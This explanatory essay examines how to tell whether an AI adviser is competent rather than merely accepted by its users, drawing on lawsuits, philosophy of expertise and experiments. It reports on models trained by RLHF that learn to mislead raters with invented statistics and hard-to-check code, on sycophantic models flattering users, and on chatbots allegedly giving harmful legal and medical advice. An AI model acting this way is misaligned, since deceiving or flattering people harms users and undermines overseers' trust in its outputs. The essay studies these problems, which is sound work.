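# How to establish that an AI adviser is competent rather than merely accepted by its users

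## Competence, acceptance and ground truth

An AI adviser is a computer program that answers questions people would otherwise take to a specialist, such as a doctor, lawyer or financial planner. Most of today's AI advisers are large language models (LLMs), such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. These models learn from large amounts of text to predict which words come next, and further training enables them to answer questions in ordinary language. People consult an AI adviser because they lack a specialist's knowledge, which also makes it hard for them to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. An adviser can therefore gain many satisfied users before anyone has found out whether its advice is good.

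A lawsuit in Chicago shows how this can happen. Graciela Dela Torre had sued the insurer Nippon Life over long-term disability benefits. In January 2024 she settled, accepting a payment and releasing the company from all further claims. A year later she wanted to reopen the case. Her lawyer told her she could not, because the court had dismissed it with prejudice, meaning permanently. According to the complaint that Nippon Life (2026) has since filed against OpenAI, she uploaded his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT replied that he was. She fired him and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. The court denied it on 13 February 2025 because changing one's mind about a settlement is not a reason to undo it. By Nippon Life's count, she then used ChatGPT to help her file 44 motions and similar papers in a second lawsuit.

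These are one party's allegations, and the suit against OpenAI was still pending when Kalish (2026) reviewed it in October 2026 in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*. OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT is a helpful research aid that widens access to justice and, as reported in RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, that it "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill". Kalish thinks OpenAI is trying to have it both ways, which may be true. Neither statement would have told Dela Torre what she needed to know, which was how often ChatGPT answers questions like hers correctly. To work that out from the answers themselves, she would have needed enough legal knowledge to do largely without an adviser.

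### What a claim of competence has to state

Competence here means the ability to give correct or sound advice, at a stated level, across the range of cases the adviser claims to cover. Advice can be sound even if the question has no single correct answer, or if the advice was reasonable given the facts available but the outcome was bad.

A claim of competence can be tested only if it names a domain, a range of cases within it, a level of performance, and a baseline. The baseline is what the user would have had without the adviser, such as a web search, a human professional, or a fixed rule. "This program is good at law" cannot be tested because it names only the domain. A testable claim, with invented figures, might be that when people without a lawyer ask whether they can reopen a settled federal case, the program gives the right answer at least 95 times in 100, whereas the same people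 using a web search find it 60 times in 100.

Philosophers trying to define an expert have arrived at much the same requirements. In *Experts*, Grundmann argues that expertise always belongs to a domain and takes more than a high rate of correct judgements. Someone who suspends judgement on nearly everything will make few mistakes without being an expert, so he also requires the ability to give many true answers. Testers should therefore count the questions an adviser declined as well as the ones it got wrong.

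Grundmann wants an adviser to meet an absolute threshold as well as do better than other people. Without the threshold, an adviser who is wrong more than half the time would qualify as long as everybody else was worse. For AI advisers, a threshold for average accuracy may need a separate limit on grave errors, because a program could answer 990 of 1,000 questions about dizziness correctly and fail on the ten where the cause was a blood clot.

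Grundmann measures the expert against most people at the time, but a user has more reason to compare an adviser with their own alternative. Dela Torre's alternative was a lawyer who had already given her the answer the court would give. Many people who represent themselves have no lawyer, and OpenAI's access-to-justice argument is about them. A program could therefore leave them better off even if it would leave her worse off with the same accuracy.

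Grundmann would require more than this of an expert. He imagines Max, who cannot do advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician for a friend and gets the right answer from him whenever somebody asks. Grundmann argues that Max is not an expert because he cannot reason from the evidence himself. That seems right about the word "expert", but Max is a competent adviser by the definition above, since the person who asks him gets correct mathematics. His competence depends on his friend being available. An LLM that looks up its answers in a search engine is in a similar position, and a test result for it holds only as long as the search engine works as it did during the test.

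### Three forms of acceptance

Users accept an adviser when they follow its advice, rate it highly or keep using it. They can do all three even when the advice is wrong. If the complaint is accurate, Dela Torre did all three. She acted on ChatGPT's replies, described it to a court as a tool designed to help people like her, and kept using it after the court ruled against her motion.

Users' approval of advice, their compliance with it and its correctness often diverge, because each has its own causes. Whether people follow advice depends on how much effort or money it takes and on whether they already wanted to do it. A patient may speak warmly of a doctor and not take the pills she prescribed. An employee may follow every instruction of a compliance program he detests, because his employer requires it. People also usually rate an answer within a minute or so of reading it, when little can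 have happened yet to show whether it was right. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports on a 60-year-old who consulted ChatGPT before changing his diet, took sodium bromide he had bought online, and arrived in an emergency department three months later with paranoia and hallucinations. As far as anyone can tell, he would have given the advice a good rating in the first week.

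People may keep using an AI adviser out of habit, because of its price, or because they have no alternative. Continued use therefore doesn't establish competence, though it seems the most demanding of the three because users have had time to be disappointed. Kalish cites two studies that found writing flagged as AI-made in over 18 per cent of court filings by people without a lawyer, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. This share includes hopeless motions as well as good ones, so it measures use rather than competence.

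### Four combinations

Competence and acceptance can each be present without the other.

| | Users accept the advice | Users reject the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The adviser is competent** | Next-day weather forecasts | The lawyer who told Dela Torre that she could not reopen her case |
| **The adviser is not competent** | Phrenology in the early nineteenth century | Phrenology today |

Grundmann's example of a man who was never an expert is Franz Gall, the founder of phrenology, the practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. Grundmann contrasts him with the astronomer Ptolemy, who put the earth at the centre of the universe but was still an expert by the standard of his time. Gall was not an expert even by that kind of standard, because nobody can competently assess personality from a skull. Phrenology was no more accurate when it was accepted and drew paying customers than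 it is now, when it draws almost none.

The lawyer's place in the table is tentative because the court confirmed his answer to a single question, which is weak evidence of competence across a range of cases.

The same caution applies to wrong answers, however bad. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that a former pastor, Scott Winters, sued OpenAI in July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before he had a pulmonary embolism, an often fatal blockage of an artery in the lung. The Daily Beast's *Pastor Sues ChatGPT After Medical Advice Nearly Killed Him* adds that ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him to rest in a recliner and ignore the friends and relatives who wanted him in hospital. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it in place of medical care. Even if every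 allegation is true, the case would establish only that one man accepted disastrous advice, not how often ChatGPT gives such advice to people with similar symptoms, because lawsuits arise from the cases that ended badly.

Goldman (2016), in *Expertise*, proposes that an expert is someone who can help others, especially laypeople, solve problems they could not solve alone. He rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that expertise is a standing conferred by a community. A reputation for expertise is not necessary for being an expert, since a fine surgeon who moved to town last week operates as well as before but has no reputation there. Nor is it sufficient, since a charlatan may have an excellent reputation.

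Grundmann objects that this still ties expertise too closely to its audience. A real expert may be hopeless at explaining things, and a largely incompetent person may pass on a few useful truths. Goldman partly concedes this in a note, granting that teaching is arguably a separate skill. The objection seems worth accepting for AI advisers, because a definition in terms of helping conflates whether the advice is right with whether people do better for having received it.

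### When the truth becomes known

Checking whether an adviser was right means comparing its answer with ground truth, which is the correct answer established without relying on the adviser under test. One of Dela Torre's court papers cited a federal decision called Carr v. Gateway, but in the printed volume the citation leads to a different case. When Nippon Life asked about the case by name, ChatGPT summarized the supposed decision and gave the same citation and year. Anyone who had checked the answer by asking the adviser again would have been wrongly reassured.

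Often nobody has the ground truth, so a test uses a reference standard instead, such as the majority view of a panel of doctors or a later outcome. A reference standard can be wrong. If the doctors on the panel share a mistake, a program that avoids the mistake loses marks.

How good a reference standard can be depends on the domain, particularly on when the correct answer becomes known and who can recognise it. Computer code is the easy case. Someone who asks for a program that sorts a list of dates can run it and check the result. Much of the feedback (information that reaches the user about whether the advice was right) arrives within seconds, although the check covers only what the user tried, and a security hole may go undiscovered for years.

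A forecast can be checked only after the event. A dry day does not refute an adviser who put the chance of rain at 70 per cent, so judging the adviser requires many forecasts and a record of how each turned out. That record becomes out of date if the adviser changes in the meantime, as software does every few months.

In medicine and law, there may already be a correct answer that only experts can recognise. Patients can recover after a wrong diagnosis or get worse after a right one, so they can infer less than they tend to think even from the outcome. Experts can also disagree. In the Nippon Life case, for example, competent lawyers disagree about whether an AI company practises law without a licence when its chatbot drafts a motion. A ruling will settle the question for the parties, but another court could rule differently.

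People may never agree on some questions, such as whether to forgive a brother or report a friend. A tester can check whether advice on these questions is accurate and consistent, and whether it omits anything important, but nobody has a reference standard that all reasonable people would accept for the verdict itself.

One conversation can move between these domains without the user noticing. Dela Torre's lawyer had told her whether the law let her reopen her case, which any competent litigator could have answered. She asked the program whether he was gaslighting her, and then fired him. That question was about his motives and her feelings, so hardly anything could have shown the program's reply to be wrong.

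### How much acceptance proves

Acceptance can be evidence of competence, since people do stop using calculators that give wrong sums. The strength of this evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable acceptance is if the adviser is competent than if it is not.

LR = P(accepted | competent) ÷ P(accepted | not competent)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given that the adviser is". Multiplying the prior odds that the adviser is competent by the ratio gives the updated odds. Acceptance is evidence of competence only when the ratio is above 1, meaning that users accept competent advisers more often than incompetent ones, and it provides no evidence when the ratio is exactly 1.

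Two invented examples show how much users' acceptance can raise confidence that an adviser is competent. If users accept 84 per cent of competent advisers and 80 per cent of incompetent ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.05, and someone who started at even odds ends up 51 per cent confident that an accepted adviser is competent. If users accept 90 per cent of competent advisers and 30 per cent of incompetent ones, the ratio is 3 and the same person reaches 75 per cent. Experiments with users are needed to find the real acceptance rates for AI advisers.

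The ratio can also fall below 1, in which case popularity is evidence against an adviser's competence. This happens wherever competent advisers have to say unwelcome things that incompetent ones leave out, as when Dela Torre's lawyer had to tell her no.

Favourable ratings from many users are weaker evidence of competence when the ratings are not independent. A hundred independent ratings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.05, would have a combined ratio of about 131, which is strong evidence. But the users of one chatbot all read the same confident prose. If it misleads the first of them, it will probably mislead the rest for the same reason, so the hundredth favourable rating adds almost no evidence.

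The ratio should be highest where feedback is quick. Programmers whose code keeps crashing switch to another adviser, so continued use is evidence of competence. A bad adviser keeps its users when only experts can see its errors. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay on how AI might affect what people know, describes the same asymmetry for developers, who can measure whether they have persuaded someone more easily than whether they have persuaded them of something true.

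Developers also use acceptance, which is easier to measure than competence, to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and the developer then adjusts the LLM until its answers score well with the second model. These preferences are a form of acceptance. Training on them also favours correct answers if the raters can check the answers. Otherwise, it can make right and wrong answers alike more acceptable, which pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1. Developers also train models on signals that do not depend on anyone's approval, such as whether code passes its tests, but those signals are plentiful mainly in domains where users could have seen the errors themselves.

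## Why advice can satisfy users when no competence is behind it

People can find advice satisfying even when nobody has trained the adviser to please them, and even when its answers are random. Harold Garfinkel, a sociologist who studied how people make sense of ordinary conversation, showed this in the late 1950s with an experiment that he presented to students as research on alternatives to psychotherapy. *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment alongside his little-known work on early chatbots. Each student used a microphone to ask a counsellor yes-or-no questions about a serious personal problem. Between questions, the microphone went silent while the student reflected on the last reply. The students did not know that the counsellor was answering at random.

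Random answers soon contradict each other. Suppose a student asks "Should I tell my father?" and later "Should I keep it from my father?" A counsellor who answers yes or no at random will contradict himself half the time by giving the same answer to both. Over five such pairs, the chance that he never contradicts himself is 1 in 32.

The students still heard answers to their questions. They often said they had known at once what the counsellor meant, as distinct from what he said. If his meaning was not obvious, they searched for it, for instance by asking another question, and a later reply could change what they took an earlier one to mean. In the invented example, a student who gets two yeses might decide that the counsellor wants her to tell her father, but only after her exams. That may be quite good advice, but she came up with it herself and credited it to him.

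Garfinkel explained this by what he called trust conditions. Each person in a conversation assumes that the others are following the same rules, and treats them as competent until they show otherwise. Competent here means only that they can take part in a conversation, which is far less than an adviser needs. The students made these assumptions about the counsellor, and since his replies had no meaning of their own, they had to supply it. Garfinkel thought that this extra work made them more involved in the conversation and more satisfied with it.

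The experiment had no comparison group with a real counsellor, so it does not show how much more the students would have liked good advice. It does show that an adviser can satisfy people without contributing any knowledge. The students' belief that they were talking to a counsellor presumably helped. Such cues do not persuade everyone, however. In an earlier experiment, Garfinkel played people a recording of a medical school applicant being rude at an interview, then told them that an expert had rated him among the best. Some listeners changed their first impression to match the expert's. Others reviewed what they had heard to see where they had gone wrong, but also questioned the expert.

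### ELIZA and LYRIC

Between 1964 and 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed ELIZA, a program that could play the part of a counsellor. It searched each sentence the user typed for keywords, ranked them by priority, and picked a reply from a prepared set. If the user mentioned a mother or father, ELIZA asked about the family. If it found no keyword, it could reply with a stock phrase such as "Please go on". The keywords and replies were stored in a separate script. The most famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who lets the client lead and rarely offers an opinion.

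Much of ELIZA's success with users came from its role as a Rogerian therapist. Such a therapist can ask questions without answering any and is free, as Weizenbaum put it, to "assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world". ELIZA actually knew nothing of the real world, but its role gave users no reason to find that odd. It also made hardly any statements that could prove false.

Weizenbaum meant ELIZA to show how superficial conversation with a machine was, but several early users believed that the program had genuine insight into their lives. Some people in his own office wanted time alone with it, even though they knew it was a program. Weizenbaum concluded that a short exposure could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Later writers called the tendency to read understanding into such a program the ELIZA effect.

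Garfinkel, who worked on ELIZA with some of Weizenbaum's collaborators at Harvard in 1967 and 1968, did not think these users were deluded. In his view, ELIZA supplied one half of each exchange and the person supplied the other. Anyone could read the script and say exactly what the program did to a line of text, but that would not explain the conversation, because the script covered only ELIZA's half. The users were doing with ELIZA what people do with each other in ordinary conversation. As Eisenmann and colleagues present his view, the meaning the users arrived at was a real product of the conversation, whatever one thinks of the machine.

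Garfinkel's account seems to explain the office workers better, because it does not require them to have held any false belief about the program. It also suggests that a notice reading "this is a computer program" would do little, since they did not need to be told. The two men hardly disagreed about ELIZA's competence, because neither thought it knew anything about its users' problems. People may well have thought more clearly after half an hour of its questions, but showing that ELIZA gave good advice would require evidence that they did better than they would have with a notebook or a friend who only listened.

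In 1969, at the University of California, Los Angeles, Garfinkel moved on to LYRIC, a program that Leonard and Gloria Silvern had developed to teach physics and mathematics to college students. He and his student William Korn wrote their own scripts for it and then tried to make the conversations break down. In one run, Garfinkel typed almost nothing but "Uh", "Well" and an assurance that he was thinking, until the program printed "MACHINE DOWN". In another, Korn replied with the words of a Beatles song. Eventually LYRIC printed that it had been interesting but that it had to return control to its supervisor.

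Garfinkel wanted these breakdowns because they exposed how much the user normally does to keep such a conversation going. Only fifteen runs survive in his archive, so they are illustrations rather than measurements. People who want help compensate for an adviser's failures without noticing, so a tester who wants to find those failures has to stop compensating. Failures are harder to find with today's LLMs, which can reply fluently to a string of hesitations or a song lyric, so the user sees fewer breakdowns.

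### Statements that fit almost anyone

A yes or a no leaves nearly all the interpreting to the listener, and whole sentences can leave almost as much. The Barnum effect is people's tendency to accept vague, general statements as highly accurate descriptions of themselves in particular. Suppose an adviser writes, "You are careful with money, though you have sometimes regretted a purchase." Nearly every reader will correctly agree. But an astrologer who has never met the reader could write this as easily as an accountant who has spent a week with her bank statements, so its truth is no evidence that the writer knows anything about her.

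In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) tested 238 people's belief in sham predictions about their own investing. The participants completed fictitious astrology and personality assessments and played a simulated investment game. They then read predictions that supposedly came from an AI system, from astrology and from personality psychology. Half of the participants, chosen at random, received good news about their future results, and the other half received bad news.

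People generally believed the predictions. On a seven-point scale, the estimated validity rating for a favourable AI prediction was 5.10 (for women with a bachelor's degree, the study's reference group). The same people rated the astrological predictions about two-thirds of a point lower, and those from personality psychology about the same as the AI's. They rated the AI predictions slightly higher for being personal than for validity, even though the predictions were assigned at random. They had more reservations about reliability, which they rated 0.91 points below validity.

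The Barnum effect, which Lee and colleagues offer as one possible explanation, can't be the only one. Vagueness should work as well for bad news as for good, yet people who received unfavourable predictions rated them 1.19 points less valid. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports the same preference for good news about oneself and connects it with the Pollyanna principle, a general bias towards the positive.

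The study found no evidence that analytic thinkers were more sceptical of the AI predictions. Familiarity with AI, astrology or personality psychology made no clear difference either. People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI's. Every prediction was a sham, so the experiment does not show whether people would have rated a sound forecast higher. A developer could find out how much of an adviser's rating comes from the Barnum effect by giving some users advice written for somebody else. If they rate it as highly as advice written for them, the original rating is very weak evidence that the adviser understood their case.

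### How training on approval can reward convincing answers

A person wrote the script for ELIZA's replies. An LLM trained by RLHF gets its manner partly from the approval of human raters, and that approval can rise in two ways.

approval = c × a + (1 − c) × b

Here c is the share of answers that are correct, a is the chance that a rater approves a correct answer, and b is the chance that a rater approves a wrong one, known as the false positive rate. In an invented example, half the answers are correct, and raters approve 90 per cent of the correct ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones, so approval is 65 per cent. If training raises the share of correct answers to 74 per cent, approval rises to 77 per cent. If the share of correct answers stays the same but training makes wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 64 per cent of them, approval also rises to 77 per cent. A developer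 who sees only the approval figure can't tell which has happened.

Training an LLM on human ratings can teach it to give correct answers or merely convincing ones, depending on which is easier to learn. Raters usually have little time, so they rely on shortcuts, and earlier research has found them approving flawed answers that are assertive, long or agreeable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained to predict the raters' judgements learns these shortcuts along with their better reasons, and rewards the LLM for catering to both. If the true answer is hard to find and a plausible argument is easy to produce, training favours plausible arguments, even if nobody intends to mislead.

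Wen, Zhong and colleagues set out to measure this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025), using two tasks for which they could establish the correct answer separately. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. A rater then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages average nearly 4,000 words, more than most people can read in that time. In APPS, a set of programming problems, the model wrote a program and the rater had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The rater could run the program and write tests for it.

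The 35 raters for QuALITY were experienced readers, and the ten for APPS were students who knew the programming language. Both groups judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which, and they earned more for correct verdicts. For QuALITY, the researchers tried two versions of the post-RLHF model, one trained on judgements of this task and one on the general preferences of chatbot users.

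| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | False positive rate before RLHF | False positive rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific judgements | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Wen and colleagues report in their abstract that false positives rose by 24.1 per cent for QuALITY and 18.3 per cent for APPS. These figures are percentage points, so raters went from approving about two in five wrong answers on QuALITY to nearly two in three. The raters had not become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on QuALITY both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the APPS programs written after it.

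The wrong answers had become harder to catch. On QuALITY, the trained model invented evidence that looked more authoritative, and it argued more consistently for its choice. One rater approved a wrong answer because it seemed to be supported by statistics, which the model had made up. On APPS, its wrong programs were harder to read, so raters relied on a few tests of their own, which the programs often passed. They may have passed because the model had been rewarded for any program that passed the two easiest tests. The researchers chose that reward because they had no large set of human judgements to learn from and had noticed that raters relied on simple tests.

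In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of the result to major bugs in the code. During QuALITY training, the second model scored the arguments without seeing the passage, so it could reward correctness only by luck. The LLM saw only the opening of each passage, which by their estimate lacked the necessary information in about 88 per cent of cases. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. When they repeated the training with the original set-up, each model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. Like the replies of Garfinkel's counsellor, these answers had little to do with the question, but the models could also argue for them persuasively.

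They then corrected the version of QuALITY that used general preferences. They gave both models the whole passage, which required a newer LLM, and had that LLM reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70 per cent, against 50 for guessing, and they found no sign that the LLM was gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. When they truncated the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy fell back to near chance but did not decline during training as it had in the original set-up. The original effect therefore seems fragile, and the missing text cannot fully explain it.

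Chandna and colleagues' check also has limits, because they corrected only one of the three versions and did not repeat the part with human raters. They found that the APPS set-up had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which might explain the dense code, but they did not test this. The original researchers replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage to imitate people without time to check a long document, and that cutting off long texts is common in training.

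That reply has some merit. A model whose reward cannot depend on the truth is a reasonable stand-in for an adviser trained on the approval of people who cannot check it. But in that case the experiment shows what can happen when the reward signal contains almost no information about correctness, and it is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The human verdicts still show that people can approve far more wrong answers without the answers getting any better. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and add that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users rather than paid raters.

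### Flattery and ratings

An answer can satisfy users by agreeing with them, without any invented statistics. Sycophancy is AI researchers' term for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In an example The Decoder reports from a study of sycophancy, someone asked whether it had been all right to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply was that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the intention to clean up commendable and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

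*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) probably provides the best evidence so far on whether people rate flattering advice as better advice. The researchers first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. They picked only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases on average.

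The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in all. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where the forum had blamed the person asking, and read a reply that either approved of what they had done or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to either endorse its users or disapprove of them. Participants who received approval rated the replies' quality about 9 to 15 per cent higher than those who did not. They also trusted the model more. In the two experiments where they knew they were dealing with an AI, they said they were about 13 per cent more likely to come back with a similar question.

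After discussing their own conflicts with the flattering chatbot, people were also about 25 per cent more convinced that they had been in the right and about 10 per cent less willing to make amends. Many described flattering models as objective or fair. In one experiment the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had, although an AI system had written them all. Participants thought better of the supposed human, but flattery swayed them just as much either way.

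The forum's verdict is only a reference standard, and a rather American one, though Cheng and colleagues report that their findings about the models held up when they used other people's judgements. The live conversations had no verdict, but the ratings are still informative because a chatbot set up to endorse whoever is talking would have sided with the other party just as readily if that person had come to it first. Its endorsement therefore carries almost no information about who was right. Dela Torre may have received such an endorsement when she asked ChatGPT about her lawyer, though nobody knows what it would have told the lawyer.

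The study compared approving replies with disapproving ones and left out neutral replies, which the researchers found people often took as approval. The higher ratings could therefore reflect a liking for flattery or a dislike of being told off. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) helps with this because it compared an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, without special instructions to three altered versions, one told to put accuracy before agreement and two told to flatter, mildly or strongly. All four did about equally well on ordinary knowledge questions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first ended up right 81.9 per cent of the time, the unaltered model 59.6 per cent and the version told to flatter strongly 8.7 per cent.

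In a separate study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, they rated the accurate version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust on average, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the unaltered model. The flattering versions did no better than the unaltered model. This suggests that people rated the accurate version lower because it disagreed with them, but the unaltered model was already fairly agreeable, so extra flattery may have had little room to raise the ratings.

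It would be wrong to conclude from this that people prefer false answers. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on one set of questions and collected ratings on another, where the topics were matters of opinion. The accurate version may also simply have had worse manners, since the instructions changed its tone along with its willingness to disagree. If tone is the cause, a developer could fix the ratings without touching the accuracy. What the study does show is that a company choosing among these four versions by user satisfaction would have passed over the one that best withstood pressure to give a wrong answer. (An experiment on the effect of an adviser's accuracy would have to vary it within the task that people are rating.)

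People may also rate advice highly when it has no visible effect on them. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports average quality ratings of 3.72 for an LLM's advice and 2.63 for a human adviser's. But neither kind of advice changed what people did when their choices had a pay-off, and neither made them significantly more confident than people who received no advice.

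An AI adviser can hold its users' interest for weeks by making them feel understood, and that does not require competence. ELIZA made people feel understood with a list of keywords. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week study of 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI. People usually prefer to take such matters to friends and family, but that preference was weaker in the flattering group than in the neutral group, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. The effect is small, and it concerns where people felt inclined to seek advice rather than where they went. The researchers traced it mainly to how well people felt the AI understood them and how helpful they found the conversations. Greater certainty did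 not explain it.

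## Whether users notice that an adviser is wrong

Many people have now used the same chatbot for years, and one could argue that it must therefore be competent. On this view, flattery and vague advice may win users over at first, but users can tell good advice from bad, at least after acting on it, and they stop using an adviser that turns out to be bad. An adviser that has kept its users for a long time is therefore probably good. This is roughly how people choose plumbers and restaurants, and it usually works.

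The argument needs both of its premises. Suppose an incompetent adviser gives a user n wrong answers that matter. The user notices each one with probability d, and after noticing leaves with probability q. If every error gives the user a fresh chance to notice and leave, then

P(still using it | not competent) = (1 − d × q)ⁿ

Suppose an incompetent adviser gives each user 20 wrong answers, and a user who notices an error has a one-half chance of leaving. If users notice half of the errors, about 3 in 1,000 will still be using the adviser after all 20. If they notice 5 per cent, 60 per cent will. Suppose also that 90 per cent of users stay with a competent adviser. If users notice half of the errors, continued use has a likelihood ratio of about 280 in favour of competence, which is very strong evidence. If they notice 5 per cent, the ratio is only 1.5, and someone who started at even odds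 ends up 60 per cent confident that the adviser is competent. These numbers are invented, so the argument depends on how often real users notice errors and what they do next.

### Five conversations with the same adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments on whether users notice that an adviser is wrong. Participants first answered 30 questions with two possible answers each, mostly about physics and probability, and said how sure they were. One question was whether a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day was half its day-10 size on day 5 or day 9 (the answer is day 9). The researchers had chosen questions that people find hard, and participants in the first experiments got about half of them right, about as many as they would have by guessing at random.

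Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, spending up to five minutes on each, and answered them again. The adviser was an LLM from OpenAI. The researchers told it which answer to argue for, asked it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to say false things. They warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

Over the first four conversations, the adviser built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. Some participants saw the right answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many participants it persuaded.

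| Participants' confidence before the fifth conversation | Feedback | Persuaded by an adviser with a perfect record | Persuaded by an adviser that had been right half the time | Persuaded by an adviser that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Sure, and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

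The comparison is fairer for participants who were sure, because their figures come from a single experiment in which the researchers assigned feedback at random. The figures for unsure participants come from two separate experiments. Participants who received feedback learned to discount the adviser that had always been wrong, but those who received none did not, even after four wrong answers in a row. They even gave its advice slightly more weight than that of the adviser with the perfect record, though that difference could easily be chance. Jones and colleagues had predicted that people would notice some signs of unreliability without feedback, but the fifth conversation showed no evidence that they did.

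Feedback was of limited help. Unsure participants who had just seen the adviser fail four times out of four still followed it 61 per cent of the time, although they rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7.

All of the participants behind the 67 per cent figure had started with the correct answer, and were 95 per cent sure of it on average, so the adviser with the perfect record had talked two-thirds of them into a mistake. Some deference was reasonable, because the adviser had been right four times out of four. Feedback had taught participants how good the adviser's record was, but it did not help them see that the adviser was wrong this time.

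### How much a persuaded user proves

These results give a likelihood ratio based on real behaviour, if the adviser with the perfect record counts as competent and the one that was always wrong counts as incompetent. With feedback, the ratio is 67 ÷ 21, or about 3.2, so an observer who starts at even odds and sees only that a user followed the advice would become 76 per cent confident that the adviser is competent. Without feedback, the ratio is 38 ÷ 48, or about 0.8, which would lower the observer's confidence to 44 per cent. But the difference between 38 and 48 is within chance, so it is safer to treat the ratio as 1 and leave the confidence at 50 per cent.

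When users are unsure of their own answer, the fact that they follow advice is weaker evidence that the adviser is competent. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6 when they get feedback, which raises an even chance that the adviser is competent to 61 per cent. Without feedback the ratio is almost exactly 1, so following the advice is almost no evidence either way.

Even these figures probably overstate how informative acceptance is in practice, because they compare a perfect adviser with one that is always wrong, and few real advisers are that bad. People more often have to tell a good adviser from a mediocre one. When Jones and colleagues compared a perfect adviser with one that was right half the time, unsure participants who received feedback followed the perfect adviser 95 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent. With that ratio of 1.2, seeing advice accepted once raises the observer's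 probability that the adviser is the perfect one from 50 to only 54 per cent.

### Noticing an error and trusting the adviser anyway

Users can sometimes tell good advice from bad. In first conversations, before the LLM had a track record, it persuaded 82 per cent of the people who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 60 per cent when it argued for a falsehood. Jones and colleagues estimate that this gap grew with people's confidence in their own answer, from about 1 percentage point for someone who was 50 per cent sure to 17 points for someone who was 90 per cent sure.

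People are seldom very sure of their own answer when they seek advice. In these experiments, participants gave only 21 per cent of their initial answers with at least 90 per cent confidence, and 45 per cent of those confident answers were wrong. Participants who rated themselves more expert in the subject were no better at resisting wrong advice, though those who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly better.

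The second premise fails in a more surprising way. In the experiment with unsure participants and no feedback, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded 53 per cent of those it disagreed with during the first four conversations, compared with 83 per cent for the adviser that was always right. Participants were therefore resisting many of its false claims, yet by the fifth conversation the two advisers were equally persuasive. Afterwards, participants said that the bad adviser had been wrong more often than the good one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable, which seems plausible. A user who treats an error as a one-off has noticed it but has no reason to stop using the adviser.

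The design made learning without feedback unusually hard. The researchers chose the first four questions so that each participant had got two right and two wrong, and the adviser always agreed with the participant on two and disagreed on two. Participants therefore could not judge the adviser's quality from how often it agreed with them. Outside the laboratory, someone who is usually right about a subject can learn something from how often an adviser agrees with them, and earlier research cited by Jones and colleagues found that people do this. Their result applies best to users whose own answers are no better than chance, which is roughly true of people asking about an unfamiliar point of law.

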